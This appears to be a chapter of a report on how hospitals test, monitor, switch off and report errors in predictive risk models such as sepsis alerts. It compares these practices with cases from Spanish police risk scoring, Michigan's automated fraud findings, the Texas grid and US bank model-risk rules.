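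The penalty made unsafe recommendations less common but left most of them. A fixed rule would block them all, but it could also block correct treatment, since some patients with brain injuries need high blood pressure. A safer rule would let a senior doctor override the block by stating a reason.

A staged rollout limits how many patients a fault can reach. Suppose a fault injures one in every 200 flagged patients, and each ward flags 50 patients a month. It would injure about one patient in four months on one ward, but five a month on 20 wards. However, a small rollout provides less evidence. If nobody on the first ward came to harm in those four months, the results would still be consistent with an injury rate of up to 1.5% under the 3/n rule (3/200), so the hospital should keep checking as it adds wards.

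Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues (2026), in *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI*, write about AI systems that grade clinical text, but their rule for releasing changes also suits risk models. A team should have more evidence for a change that could do more harm, affect more patients or be harder to reverse. They also advise deciding in advance what conditions would lead the team to reverse it.

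### Switching off and falling back

A fallback plan specifies when to stop using a model, who may make that decision, and what staff do instead. A plan for a sepsis alert might look like this invented example.

| Trigger | Who acts | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| No new scores for 30 minutes | Duty IT manager | Wards get a phone call, and nurses calculate NEWS for every patient |
| The share of patients with alerts doubles within a week | Sepsis lead | A doctor reviews a sample of charts that day and may pause the alerts |
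| Scores use the wrong patient's data | Any senior clinician on duty | The alerts go off at once, and staff recheck patients with recent scores |
| The whole record system goes down | Hospital incident lead | Staff move to paper charts and paper NEWS scores |

The second trigger calls for a review instead of an automatic shutdown because a surge in alerts can mean that more patients are seriously ill, as it did early in the pandemic. When the scores use the wrong patient's data, waiting for a committee is more dangerous than losing the alerts for a night. The committee can decide later whether to switch the alerts back on.

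Staff need a fallback for the model. NEWS is suitable because it needs no computer, but it is not specific to sepsis, so nurses would also need to check for signs of infection. Other services have had simpler fallbacks, such as filling in the QRISK2 form by hand or letting transplant centres choose liver recipients themselves.

A fallback that runs on the same computers as the model may fail at the same time. Waseem and colleagues recall the WannaCry cyberattack of 2017, which disrupted more than 40 hospitals in England and forced staff back to paper records. Such an attack can deprive a hospital of its sepsis model, any automatic NEWS calculation and quick access to earlier blood results at once. Patients may then be harmed for many reasons besides the missing predictions, so the attack is weak evidence about the danger of losing only a model. But it shows a fallback needs printed charts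 and staff who know how to use them.

Restarting the model also has risks. If nurses recorded vital signs on paper during the outage, the electronic record will have a gap when the model comes back. At a hospital where a blank oxygen field counts as room air, the model could give a reassuring score to a patient who has been on oxygen for hours. Staff should enter the latest readings before the alerts resume.

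A rehearsal can show whether the fallback plan would work at night with the usual staff. If a full set of observations and a NEWS score take five minutes per patient, one nurse needs 2 hours and 20 minutes for a 28-bed ward, and four nurses need 35 minutes. The hospital can time this during a planned software update, when the model is off anyway, and decide in advance which patients the nurses should check first.

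## Surveys, incident reports and rules: what hospitals check and report

Silent trials, hazard logs and rehearsals take staff time, and hospitals differ in how much of this work they do. The most detailed figures come from the United States, where the government helps pay for a yearly American Hospital Association survey on information technology. The main weakness of these figures is that hospitals report on themselves.

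### How many US hospitals check their models

*Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues, 2025) analysed 2023 survey answers from 2,425 hospitals and found that 65% used predictive models. Of the hospitals using models, 61% had checked accuracy on their own data and 44% had checked for bias, such as more false alerts for one racial group than for another. For 2024, Chang and colleagues reported that 82% of hospitals with models had checked accuracy, 74% had checked for bias, and 79% had evaluated or monitored models after launch.

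The figures of 61% and 82% don't show that accuracy checks spread that much among these hospitals in a year. The survey asked each hospital what share of its models it had evaluated, and the 2024 figures include hospitals that had evaluated only a few. Chang and colleagues also analysed the 2023 answers, and their count of hospitals that had evaluated all or most of their models is close to the earlier figures of 61% and 44%.

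| Hospitals with predictive models that had | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Checked the accuracy of at least a few models | 80% | 82% |
| Checked the accuracy of all or most models | 63% | 71% |
| Checked at least a few models for bias | 73% | 74% |
| Checked all or most models for bias | 44% | 57% |
| Monitored at least a few models after launch | Not asked | 79% |
| Monitored all or most models after launch | Not asked | 58% |

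The share of hospitals that check any models hardly changed, but more hospitals now check most of their models. Some of that rise may come from a change in which hospitals answered, since the response rate fell from 58% to 51%. Chang and colleagues weighted the answers to correct for differences such as size and region, but weighting cannot account for hospitals that ignored the survey because nobody there keeps track of their models. The survey also changed how it asked about using models. Hospitals chose from a list of model types in 2023 but answered yes or no for each type in 2024, which may have prompted more of them to report using a model.

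The survey was meant for the person who knew most about the hospital's information technology, usually the chief information officer. Yet 15% answered "don't know" about accuracy checks, 18% about monitoring and 21% about bias. Only about 3% said they had checked no models for accuracy. A hospital is unlikely to find a fault in a model quickly if its chief information officer doesn't know whether anyone monitors its models.

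A hospital could answer "yes" whether it had calculated sensitivity once, on 200 patients, or did so every month. The question also let hospitals count tests on data from anywhere in their health system. Average results for a system can hide a problem at one site, as they did in the Yale trial of kidney alerts.

### Which hospitals lag

Small and independent hospitals are less likely to use predictive models, and those that use them are less likely to check them. These are the 2024 figures, with the last two columns covering only hospitals that use models.

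| Type of hospital | Uses predictive models | Checked accuracy of all or most | Monitored all or most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of a multi-hospital system | 86% | 76% | 62% |
| Independent | 37% | 41% | 38% |
| Uses the leading record software | 90% | 80% | 63% |
| Uses other record software | 50% | 52% | 49% |
| Critical access (very small and remote) | 50% | 59% | 47% |
| Not critical access | 80% | 74% | 61% |

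The gap between independent hospitals and those in multi-hospital systems grew from 2023 to 2024. The share checking the accuracy of most models rose from 66% to 76% in multi-hospital systems and fell from 44% to 41% among independent hospitals. The drop is small enough to be due to chance, but independent hospitals did not share in the improvement.

Hospitals could not fully close this gap by checking more diligently. A hospital with 20 sepsis cases a month may need most of a year to notice that its model has become less sensitive. An independent hospital also has to pay for all of its own testing, while a health system can pay one team to test a model for ten hospitals.

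Central testing also makes the survey harder to interpret. Among for-profit hospitals, 83% reported checking most models for accuracy and 83% for bias, and both figures were 85% the year before. The close match between the two figures suggests that the head offices of a few chains may have answered for many hospitals, in which case the survey counts a single decision many times.

In 74% of hospitals with models, more than one group was accountable for evaluating them, and in a quarter, four groups were. Hospitals named IT staff least often (41%), although IT staff may be the first able to notice a data feed that has stopped or a wrong code mapping like the one in QRISK2. When several groups share the evaluation, it is also unclear who can switch a model off. In Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026), Marcus Schabacker, who heads the patient-safety nonprofit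 ECRI, urges hospitals to decide this before they introduce a tool.

### What device reports and recalls show

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) collects reports of deaths, injuries and malfunctions involving medical devices. In *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports* (2024), Handley, Krevat and colleagues read 429 reports about devices that use AI. In 108 of them, the AI might have contributed to the problem. Another 148 contained too little information to tell. The person who files a report may have no way of knowing what the software calculated.

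*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Patel and colleagues, 2025) reports that, of 950 AI-enabled devices the FDA had authorised by late 2024, 60 had been the subject of 182 recalls, most often because of a wrong diagnosis or measurement. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. This suggests that testing before launch missed faults, though manufacturers may also watch new products more closely. A recall can mean a software correction rather than the removal of a product, and it may involve a part of the device unrelated to AI.

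Neither study can give an error rate, because nobody knows how often hospitals used each device or how many faults went unreported. Most AI-enabled devices analyse medical images, so the studies reveal little about sepsis scores or staffing forecasts.

### Why many hospital models never enter the system

Many predictive models are not medical devices under US law. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts software that advises clinicians if it meets several conditions. It must not analyse medical images or signals such as heart tracings, and clinicians must be able to review the basis for its advice so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software.

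The FDA's 2022 guidance treats sepsis alerts as medical devices, along with other software that analyses a patient's data to detect a life-threatening condition and alerts staff, who would have little time to check the reasoning. A January 2026 revision relaxed the approach to some software that gives a single recommendation, but still treated urgent alerts as devices. But FDA guidance is not legally binding, and hundreds of hospitals had adopted Epic's first sepsis model by 2021 without FDA authorisation.

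The Act also excludes administrative software, including programs for scheduling appointments, managing population health and predicting future use of care from insurance claims. Forecasts of missed appointments and staffing needs are therefore outside device law. The cost-based score for choosing patients for care management probably is too. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*, reports that the FDA is considering a new framework for AI-enabled devices, but the framework would not by itself cover software that isn't a device.

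According to Chang and colleagues, half of the hospitals with predictive models use some that they built themselves, and these models have no outside manufacturer to file a report. Even when a model is a regulated device, hospitals have to report only deaths and serious injuries that it may have caused or contributed to. They can choose whether to report a malfunction that staff caught in time.

### Why staff rarely report a missed prediction

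A sepsis model's miss is harder for staff to recognise than a wrong drug or a broken pump, because nothing appears on the screen and the patient looks like any other whose sepsis is getting worse. To recognise the miss as an incident, someone would have to look up the earlier scores, compare them with the alert threshold and consider whether an alert would have led to earlier treatment. In the Houston emergency departments, most visits involving sepsis never set off an alert, and staff had no particular reason to treat any of them as a software failure.

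At a hospital with 40,000 encounters a year and the same rates as Michigan, the model would miss about 650 cases of sepsis a year. If in one of every 50 of those cases the lack of an alert reassured staff and they treated the patient too late to prevent an injury, there would be 13 injuries a year. If staff traced one in ten of those injuries to the model, the hospital would file about one report a year, which would look like an isolated event.

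Hospitals may record harm from other kinds of error as something else. If a false alert leads to an unneeded antibiotic and the patient has an allergic reaction, staff will probably report a drug reaction. If a forecast that is too low leaves a ward short of nurses, they may report a staffing shortage. A hospital could find more of these cases by adding questions to its existing reviews of deaths and serious injuries, such as what the model predicted, whether anyone saw the prediction and what they did next.

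Poor reporting is a problem well beyond predictive models. In its 2026 list of the ten main patient-safety concerns, ECRI ranked failure to recognise and report harm fifth and a culture of blame eighth.

### ECRI's reports of AI errors

ECRI's Problem Reporting Network has collected reports about medical technology since 1972. In August 2026 ECRI extended it to errors involving AI, including those that staff catch before they reach a patient. Anyone who works in health care can report a suspected error. ECRI's clinicians and engineers investigate and tell the person who reported it what they found. If they identify a wider danger, they warn manufacturers, hospitals and regulators. The network accepts reports about any AI tool used in care, so it can cover models that the FDA does not regulate.

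ECRI announced the change along with a survey of 124 people. Over the past year, 31% had come across AI output that they believed was wrong or misleading, 34% had not, and 35% were unsure, even though most respondents were responsible for quality, safety, risk or compliance. About 11 people (9%) said an error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care. These figures cover all kinds of AI, and respondents most often encountered programs that write up consultations, so the survey does not measure how often predictive models cause harm.

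Schabacker said the network had begun to receive AI reports by November 2026, but he gave no findings. Even a large collection of reports would not show how common errors are, because a hospital that reports many may just be better at noticing them. The reports would mainly help reveal when the same fault occurs at several hospitals. If five hospitals each reported one patient whose score was calculated with the oxygen field empty, ECRI could warn other hospitals.

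ECRI also has an FDA contract to help develop a way to measure how AI-enabled devices perform in hospitals over time. Unlike incident reports, such measurements could include correct predictions as well as errors, and so give an error rate. Schabacker was still looking for hospitals to take part.

### What US rules require

US rules cover suppliers' disclosures more fully than hospitals' checks. The American Medical Association's summary of federal policy describes a rule, completed in December 2023, that requires suppliers of electronic record software to give users certain information about the AI tools in it. The requirement took effect in January 2025. For a predictive model, the information includes its intended use, the data used to develop it, how the developer tested it and how well it performed.

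This would help a hospital see, for example, that a developer had tested a model only in emergency departments. But the rule sets no minimum accuracy and does not require hospitals to read the information or test the model themselves. In December 2025 the US health department proposed removing these disclosure requirements as part of wider cuts to the rules for record software. If they are removed, a hospital would have to get the information through its contract, which is harder for a small independent hospital than for a large health system. Schabacker wants suppliers to provide something like a nutrition label, and advises buyers to ask which hospitals with similar patients already use the product.

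The federal rule against discriminatory decision tools places some responsibility on users. But a doctor can do little about a model if she cannot see its inputs or what it was trained to predict, so users' ability to meet this responsibility depends partly on what suppliers disclose.

In September 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI published guidance on the responsible use of AI. It advises hospitals to decide who oversees AI, assess risks and bias, monitor performance, train staff and report safety events confidentially. The guidance is voluntary, so a hospital could pass its accreditation inspection without having tested its sepsis model.

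### The European Union's postponed duties

The EU's AI Act has stricter rules for systems it classes as high-risk. Suppliers must manage risks, control the quality of their data and design the systems so that people can oversee them. Organisations that use the systems must assign trained people to oversee them, monitor the systems, keep the systems' automatic logs for at least six months and tell the supplier about serious incidents. The logs could help investigators see what a model had predicted before a patient got worse.

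None of these duties applies yet. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They now start on 2 December 2027 for listed sensitive uses, including systems for triaging emergency patients, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that need outside safety approval under other EU laws, such as many medical devices.

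During the delay, EU device law still requires manufacturers to report serious incidents. But a report depends on someone noticing that the model was involved, and the Act's requirements for monitoring and logs cannot yet help with that.

### Who should pay when a prediction injures someone

In October 2026 the AMA, the largest US doctors' group, proposed a framework for deciding who is liable when clinical AI harms a patient. *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the framework divides responsibility among doctors, developers and health systems. It also targets indemnification clauses, contract terms that can make a customer cover a supplier's legal costs. According to *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026), the argument is that doctors should not have to stop AI from harming patients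 when much of its development and use is outside their control.

Bettelheim reports that in November the AMA called for state and federal laws to protect doctors who used an AI product as intended. The AMA also wants developers to carry liability insurance and disclose their products' limits. If a hospital, insurer or supplier requires doctors to use a particular product, it wants that organisation to be responsible for harmful errors. Nashville Medical News describes a similar AMA policy under which anyone who requires the use of AI must accept all the liability.

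The AMA's argument fits several of the faults researchers have found, though it has an obvious interest in protecting its members. A GP could not have seen the wrong code mapping behind a QRISK2 score. A ward doctor usually doesn't choose the alert threshold or decide how long the software silences repeat alerts. The AMA gives the example of a plausible treatment recommendation based on incomplete laboratory results, which the doctor may be unable to check.

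Bettelheim reports that hospitals generally want developers and suppliers to monitor performance, because flaws are hard to find in a system whose workings are hidden. AdvaMed, which represents device manufacturers, wants the FDA to avoid monitoring requirements that add work regardless of a product's risk. Neither position responds directly to the AMA, but they suggest that hospitals and manufacturers, which would take on more liability, would both resist taking on most of the responsibility. Leaving all monitoring to suppliers would also be impractical, because hospitals hold the data on patients' outcomes and know how their staff respond to alerts.

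Contracts can already shift responsibility to doctors. Bettelheim describes a wrongful-death case in Alabama in which the developer of a tool that screened for heart abnormalities was not held liable, because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors. Similar wording could weaken the protection the AMA wants. If the instructions tell doctors to use their own judgement, a supplier could argue that a doctor who followed a wrong prediction had not used the product as intended.

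Dividing responsibility by role would still leave hard cases. Suppose a sepsis model misses a patient, who then dies. The developer might truthfully say that it disclosed a sensitivity of 60%, the hospital might truthfully say that it used the recommended threshold, and the doctor might truthfully say that she saw no alert. The family would usually also have to show that earlier treatment would probably have saved the patient, which is hard to prove for one person.

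If the law protected doctors from being sued for following a wrong prediction, some might check predictions less carefully. But the present system can also push doctors to follow the model. Medical Economics' *The new malpractice frontier* (2025) suggests that using AI may become part of the standard of care, the level of skill that courts expect from a reasonable doctor. A doctor could then face a claim for dismissing a correct alert as well as for following a wrong one. The AMA said in 2025 that worries about liability were making doctors hesitate to adopt AI.

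Fear of a lawsuit can also discourage staff from reporting errors. US law partly addresses this by keeping many reports to certified patient safety organisations confidential and out of most court cases. ECRI runs one of these organisations, which has gathered more than 8 million reports of safety events. A nurse who suspects that a missing alert delayed a patient's antibiotics may be more willing to report it if her report cannot be used as evidence against her.

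## Inquiries and safety practice outside health care

Hospital staff rarely report wrong predictions, so there are few detailed accounts of how hospital models fail. Inquiries, courts and auditors have looked more closely at failures in some other fields, including policing in Spain, where officers score the risk of further violence against women, and public benefits in Michigan, where the state used software to detect fraud. Electricity operators and banks have long planned for their forecasts to be wrong.

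### A police score for the risk of further violence

When a woman in Spain reports violence by a current or former partner, the police enter her answers to their questions in VioGén, a system that scores the risk that he will attack her again. Each risk level has its own protection measures. According to AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence*, officers occasionally make discreet checks on women with the lowest scores. For women with the highest scores, police may provide an alarm button, track the man's movements or guard the woman's house. Officers repeat the assessment at intervals that depend on the risk level.

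A score that is too low can therefore leave a woman in danger with little protection. The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024), a reprinted New York Times investigation, reports that since 2007 current or former partners have killed at least 247 women whom VioGén had assessed. A judicial review examined 98 of these killings, and VioGén had rated 55 of the women as negligible or low risk.

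These deaths show that a low score does not mean a woman is safe, but they do not give an error rate. Calculating one would also require knowing how many women with low scores survived. If 56% of all assessed women had negligible or low scores, the same share as among the 98 deaths, the score would be useless for predicting killings. If 80% had such scores, partners killed these women about a third as often as women with higher scores. The deaths also leave out any women whom police protection saved.

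Killings are also too rare for any score to predict them well. González-Álvarez, Loinaz and colleagues (2020) put the rate of partner homicide at about 0.30 per 100,000 women. The rate is higher among women who have reported violence, so suppose partners will kill 15 of 100,000 assessed women. A score that flagged 12 of the 15 and only 10% of the others would still flag about 10,000 women who would not be killed, too many for the police to guard.

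Repeat violence is more common, so researchers can measure how well VioGén predicts it. *Protocol for the police gender violence risk assessment (VPR4.0)* (2019) followed 7,147 new complaints for 320 days. The police recorded further violence in 14.3% of cases. The score had a sensitivity of 79%, a specificity of 35% and an AUROC of 0.62. For 1,000 complaints, these rates give the following counts.

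| | Further violence recorded | None recorded | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 113 | 557 | 670 |
| Not flagged | 30 | 300 | 330 |

About 17% of the flagged women suffered further recorded violence, compared with 9% of the others. The score may be better than these figures suggest, because protection may have prevented attacks on some flagged women. It may also be worse, because the study could not count unreported attacks.

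Police officers can overrule the score, but officials told the New York Times that officers accept it about 95% of the time. That is a lot of trust in a score with an AUROC of 0.62, though officers may often have reached the same view on their own. The BBC's *Police algorithm said Lina was at 'medium' risk. Then she was killed* quotes an expert who says there are no good answers about how officers use the tool.

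The meaning of a risk level may also depend on police budgets. Eticas' *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022) argues that the system gives only as many "extreme" scores as the police can afford to act on. According to the copy of its findings in the AI Incident Database, the number of women receiving protection rose from around 3,000 in 2015 to almost 9,000 in 2021. The claim about budgets is hard to check because the interior ministry has rarely let academics use VioGén's data. If it is right, two women in equal danger could get different scores in different years.

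A new version of the system, VioGén 2, began operating in October 2024, and a new police protocol was due to take effect on 1 July 2025, according to Spain's Ministry of Territorial Policy (2025). The trade union CCOO explains that the protocol abolishes the lowest of the five risk levels, "no risk detected", leaving low, medium, high and extreme. The Interior Ministry's *Datos Estadísticos Sistema VioGén* (2025) states that each remaining level carries compulsory protection and follow-up. Police can therefore no longer label a woman who has reported violence as having no detectable risk, but changing the labels does not make the score better at identifying which women are in most danger.

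A hospital could copy the rule that even the lowest score comes with some minimum care and a date for reassessment. It could also review every death from sepsis to see what the model had predicted, as long as it checked a sample of survivors too. Hospitals learn of errors sooner. In the VioGén study, only 56.5% of the repeat violence came within three months, while a hospital usually knows within days whether a patient has sepsis.

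### False accusations of fraud in Michigan

VioGén's worst errors are low scores for women in danger, but in Michigan the harm came from false positives. The state's unemployment agency used a $52 million computer system, MiDAS, to find people who had claimed benefits dishonestly. University of Michigan STPP (2024), a public policy programme, describes the financial pressure behind it. Unemployment had peaked at 15.3%, and in 2010 the agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion.

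Bridge Michigan reports that the state later admitted that no human had double-checked MiDAS's conclusions, and that the system had automatically added large fines and penalties. Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) dates the false accusations to between October 2013 and August 2015.

The state reviewed more than 20,000 of the fraud findings and found that 93% were wrong, according to Bridge Magazine. The state auditor separately found that only 8% of appeals ended with the fraud finding upheld. The review is better evidence of how often the fraud findings were wrong overall, because people who appeal are more likely to be innocent. Both figures cover only people MiDAS flagged for fraud, so they don't measure its error rate across all claimants.

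The review's result is equivalent to a PPV of about 7% for a hospital model, not far below the 13% for Epic's sepsis alert at the University of Michigan's hospital. The sepsis alert can still be useful because it prompts a clinician to examine the patient, which usually takes only a few minutes if the alert is wrong, but a wrong fraud finding led directly to a fine. Bridge Magazine describes a worker who kept records of every payment the state took from him, and a woman who declared bankruptcy.

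The accused had a right of appeal, but the auditor found that in 2014 the agency had not given people proper notice of the accusations, so many missed the deadline. Some sued in 2015. In 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that they could receive compensation, and the state agreed to pay $20 million. A judge gave the settlement final approval fifteen months later. Michigan Public (2022) reports that not everyone wrongly accused could claim a share.

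Manual checks cause delays. Michigan Capitol Confidential describes a later audit of the same agency, covering the pandemic. Staff had closed 99.9% of 300,000 fraud referrals after manual review, but about 800,000 fraud investigations were still open in December 2022. The agency had made no payments on nearly 80% of these open cases, so anyone in that group with an honest claim was still waiting for money.

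Hospitals should copy a practice that Michigan adopted too late and have a person check a prediction before it is used to take something away from someone. This matters most when a model moves a patient down a waiting list, excludes them from extra care or double-books their appointment. Hospitals could also tell patients about such decisions and let them appeal, as the draft changes to the UK liver scheme propose. An appeal would not help a patient whose sepsis the model has missed, because the patient would not know about the prediction and the appeal would come too late. Hospitals also often cannot undo an injury, unlike Michigan, which could refund fines.

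### Electricity reserves and the Texas blackouts

Electricity operators have to match supply to demand continuously, and they assume their forecasts will be wrong. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs most of the state's grid, pays some power stations, batteries and large customers to stand ready to supply more or use less. It bases the size of this reserve on its past forecast errors.

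ERCOT (2025) sets out the rule it used until the end of 2025 for reserves that can respond within 30 minutes. For each month and block of hours, it collected the errors in its forecasts of net load (demand minus wind and solar output) from the same month in the previous three years. For most hours, it then took a percentile of these errors between the 75th and the 95th, choosing a higher one for hours when net load tends to rise quickly. It subtracted the faster reserves it already held and added allowances for power-station breakdowns and for new wind and solar farms, since more of these farms would make future errors larger than past ones.

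Suppose the 95th percentile of the errors for summer evenings is 4,000 megawatts (MW), ERCOT already holds 500 MW of faster reserves, breakdowns call for 1,500 MW and new solar farms for 300 MW. The requirement is

4,000 − 500 + 1,500 + 300 = 5,300 MW.

The method is much like staffing a hospital to a percentile of demand, and it has the same weakness when very large errors are more common than in the records.

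In February 2021, a winter storm exposed this weakness in ERCOT's seasonal planning. FERC and NERC's *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021), the official inquiry, compares ERCOT's most extreme winter scenario with what happened.

| | Extreme scenario | February 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Peak demand | 67,208 MW | 76,819 MW (estimate without power cuts) |
| Generating capacity out of service | 13,953 MW | 34,000 MW (average over two days) |

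The extreme scenario left only 1,352 MW to spare. Actual demand was about 9,600 MW higher than the scenario assumed and outages were about 20,000 MW higher, so failed generators accounted for roughly two-thirds of the excess. A better demand forecast would not have prevented the crisis, since ERCOT's forecast the day before the peak was off by only 0.05%.

The plan failed largely because the cold simultaneously increased the use of heating, froze equipment at power stations and cut the supply of natural gas that many stations burn. ERCOT's scenarios had not combined extreme demand, extensive breakdowns and very little wind. The inquiry calculated that combining them would have shown a shortfall of 3,927 MW, far smaller than the real shortage but enough to serve as a warning.

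Operators cut off up to 20,000 MW of demand to keep the grid from collapsing. At one point they had nine minutes to prevent more generators from disconnecting automatically, which could have blacked out the entire system. The cuts also took power from some gas facilities, leaving power stations with even less fuel. More than 4.5 million people in Texas lost power, some for four days. At least 210 people died during the storm, most of them from causes connected to the outages, such as hypothermia and carbon monoxide poisoning. Regulators had recommended better protection against cold after a similar event in 2011, but 26 generating units in ERCOT's area still had no winter plan.

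ERCOT has since changed how it estimates risk. Its monthly outlook, *MORA August 2026* (2026), gives the probability of an emergency as well as fixed scenarios. *Recommendation regarding 2026 ERCOT Methodologies for Determining Minimum Ancillary Service Requirement* (Mago, 2025) describes a simulation for daily reserves that draws many combinations of forecast errors and breakdowns. The simulation adds reserves until they are expected to fall below a warning level once in ten years.

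In July 2026, ERCOT disclosed in *Discrepancy from 2026 Ancillary Services Methodology* (2026) that data-processing errors in the simulation had made the forecasts look more reliable than they were. As a result, the reserve requirement had been about 3,700 MW too low in an average hour since January. The market's independent monitor had reported in September 2025 that its own model gave different results from ERCOT's even with the same settings. That difference may have had other causes, but it was a reason to check the software before relying on it.

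No shortage followed, and the two sides disagree about why. Writing for the monitor in *IMM Commentary on the 2027 AS Methodology*, McDonald and Reimers (2026) argue that the model must overestimate the danger, since reserves never fell to the warning level despite a severe winter storm and record summer demand. ERCOT replies that more spare capacity was available than it had expected, partly because of new batteries. Both could be right, because a model that underestimates spare capacity will overestimate the danger. But several months without a shortage are weak evidence about the chance of another storm like the one in 2021. ERCOT decided to keep the lower requirement for the rest of 2026, with increases in a limited number of hours.

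Hospitals could record their own forecast errors by season and time of day and use them to decide how many nurses to keep on call. They should also plan for problems that share a cause. If high demand and high staff absence each occur on one day in 20 and are unrelated, they will coincide on about one day in 400. If flu outbreaks cause both, they could coincide on nearly one day in 20.

Hospitals have a harder time holding reserves than grid operators do. A grid operator can call on a battery within minutes, but a nurse at home needs time to travel. A grid operator can also cut off some customers to protect the rest, which a ward cannot do with its patients. Grid operators learn the size of every forecast error within hours and collect thousands of results a year. Hospitals get similar feedback on bed forecasts, but much less on rare events such as cardiac arrests.

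### Model rules for banks

Banks use models for decisions such as whom to lend to, and US supervisors have published advice on managing the risks since 2011. Three federal agencies issued the current version, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, on 17 April 2026. It replaced the 2011 guidance, SR 11-7, which many descriptions of good practice still cite.

The guidance describes an inventory of all models in use or under development, with enough information to understand their risks. People with the expertise, independence and standing to force changes should challenge each model. Validation normally comes before first use. If a bank urgently needs a model before then, it should consider limiting the model's use or monitoring it more closely. Using a model for a new purpose calls for further analysis, and monitoring continues for as long as the bank uses it. A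 bank should also validate models it buys, even if the supplier keeps the code secret. How much work each model needs depends on its purpose and on how much of the business relies on it.

Much of this is optional. The OCC, one of the three agencies, explains in its bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026) that supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for failing to follow the guidance, but can still act if poor management of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. The guidance is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it excludes generative AI.

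There is little evidence that these practices work. The agencies cite fifteen years of supervisory experience and comments from the industry, but give no figures on whether banks that followed the earlier guidance made fewer errors or lost less money. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), a law firm's summary, says banks and their suppliers relied heavily on that guidance, but reliance alone does not show fewer errors or losses. Researchers could compare banks that came under it in 2011 with those whose supervisor, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, adopted it only in 2017, though the two groups may differ in other ways. According to the guidance, serious risk can remain even after rigorous validation.

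An inventory would still be an easy improvement for many hospitals, given how many chief information officers could not say whether anyone had checked their models. For a sepsis model, the entry could list the version, the alert threshold, the silencing period, the date of the last local validation and the person who can switch it off. A hospital should define "model" more broadly than the banks' guidance does, because that definition leaves out simple arithmetic and fixed rules, so it would probably miss the NEWS score and the kidney alerts that preceded extra deaths at two hospitals.

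Banks often wait longer than hospitals to learn whether a prediction was right, since a borrower may take years to default. But banks can set money aside to cover losses from bad predictions, and a hospital cannot make up for a death with money. Large banks can also get independent review more easily, because they can employ a separate team to test their models. A small hospital may have only one person who understands its sepsis model, so it would need to share an independent reviewer with other hospitals.
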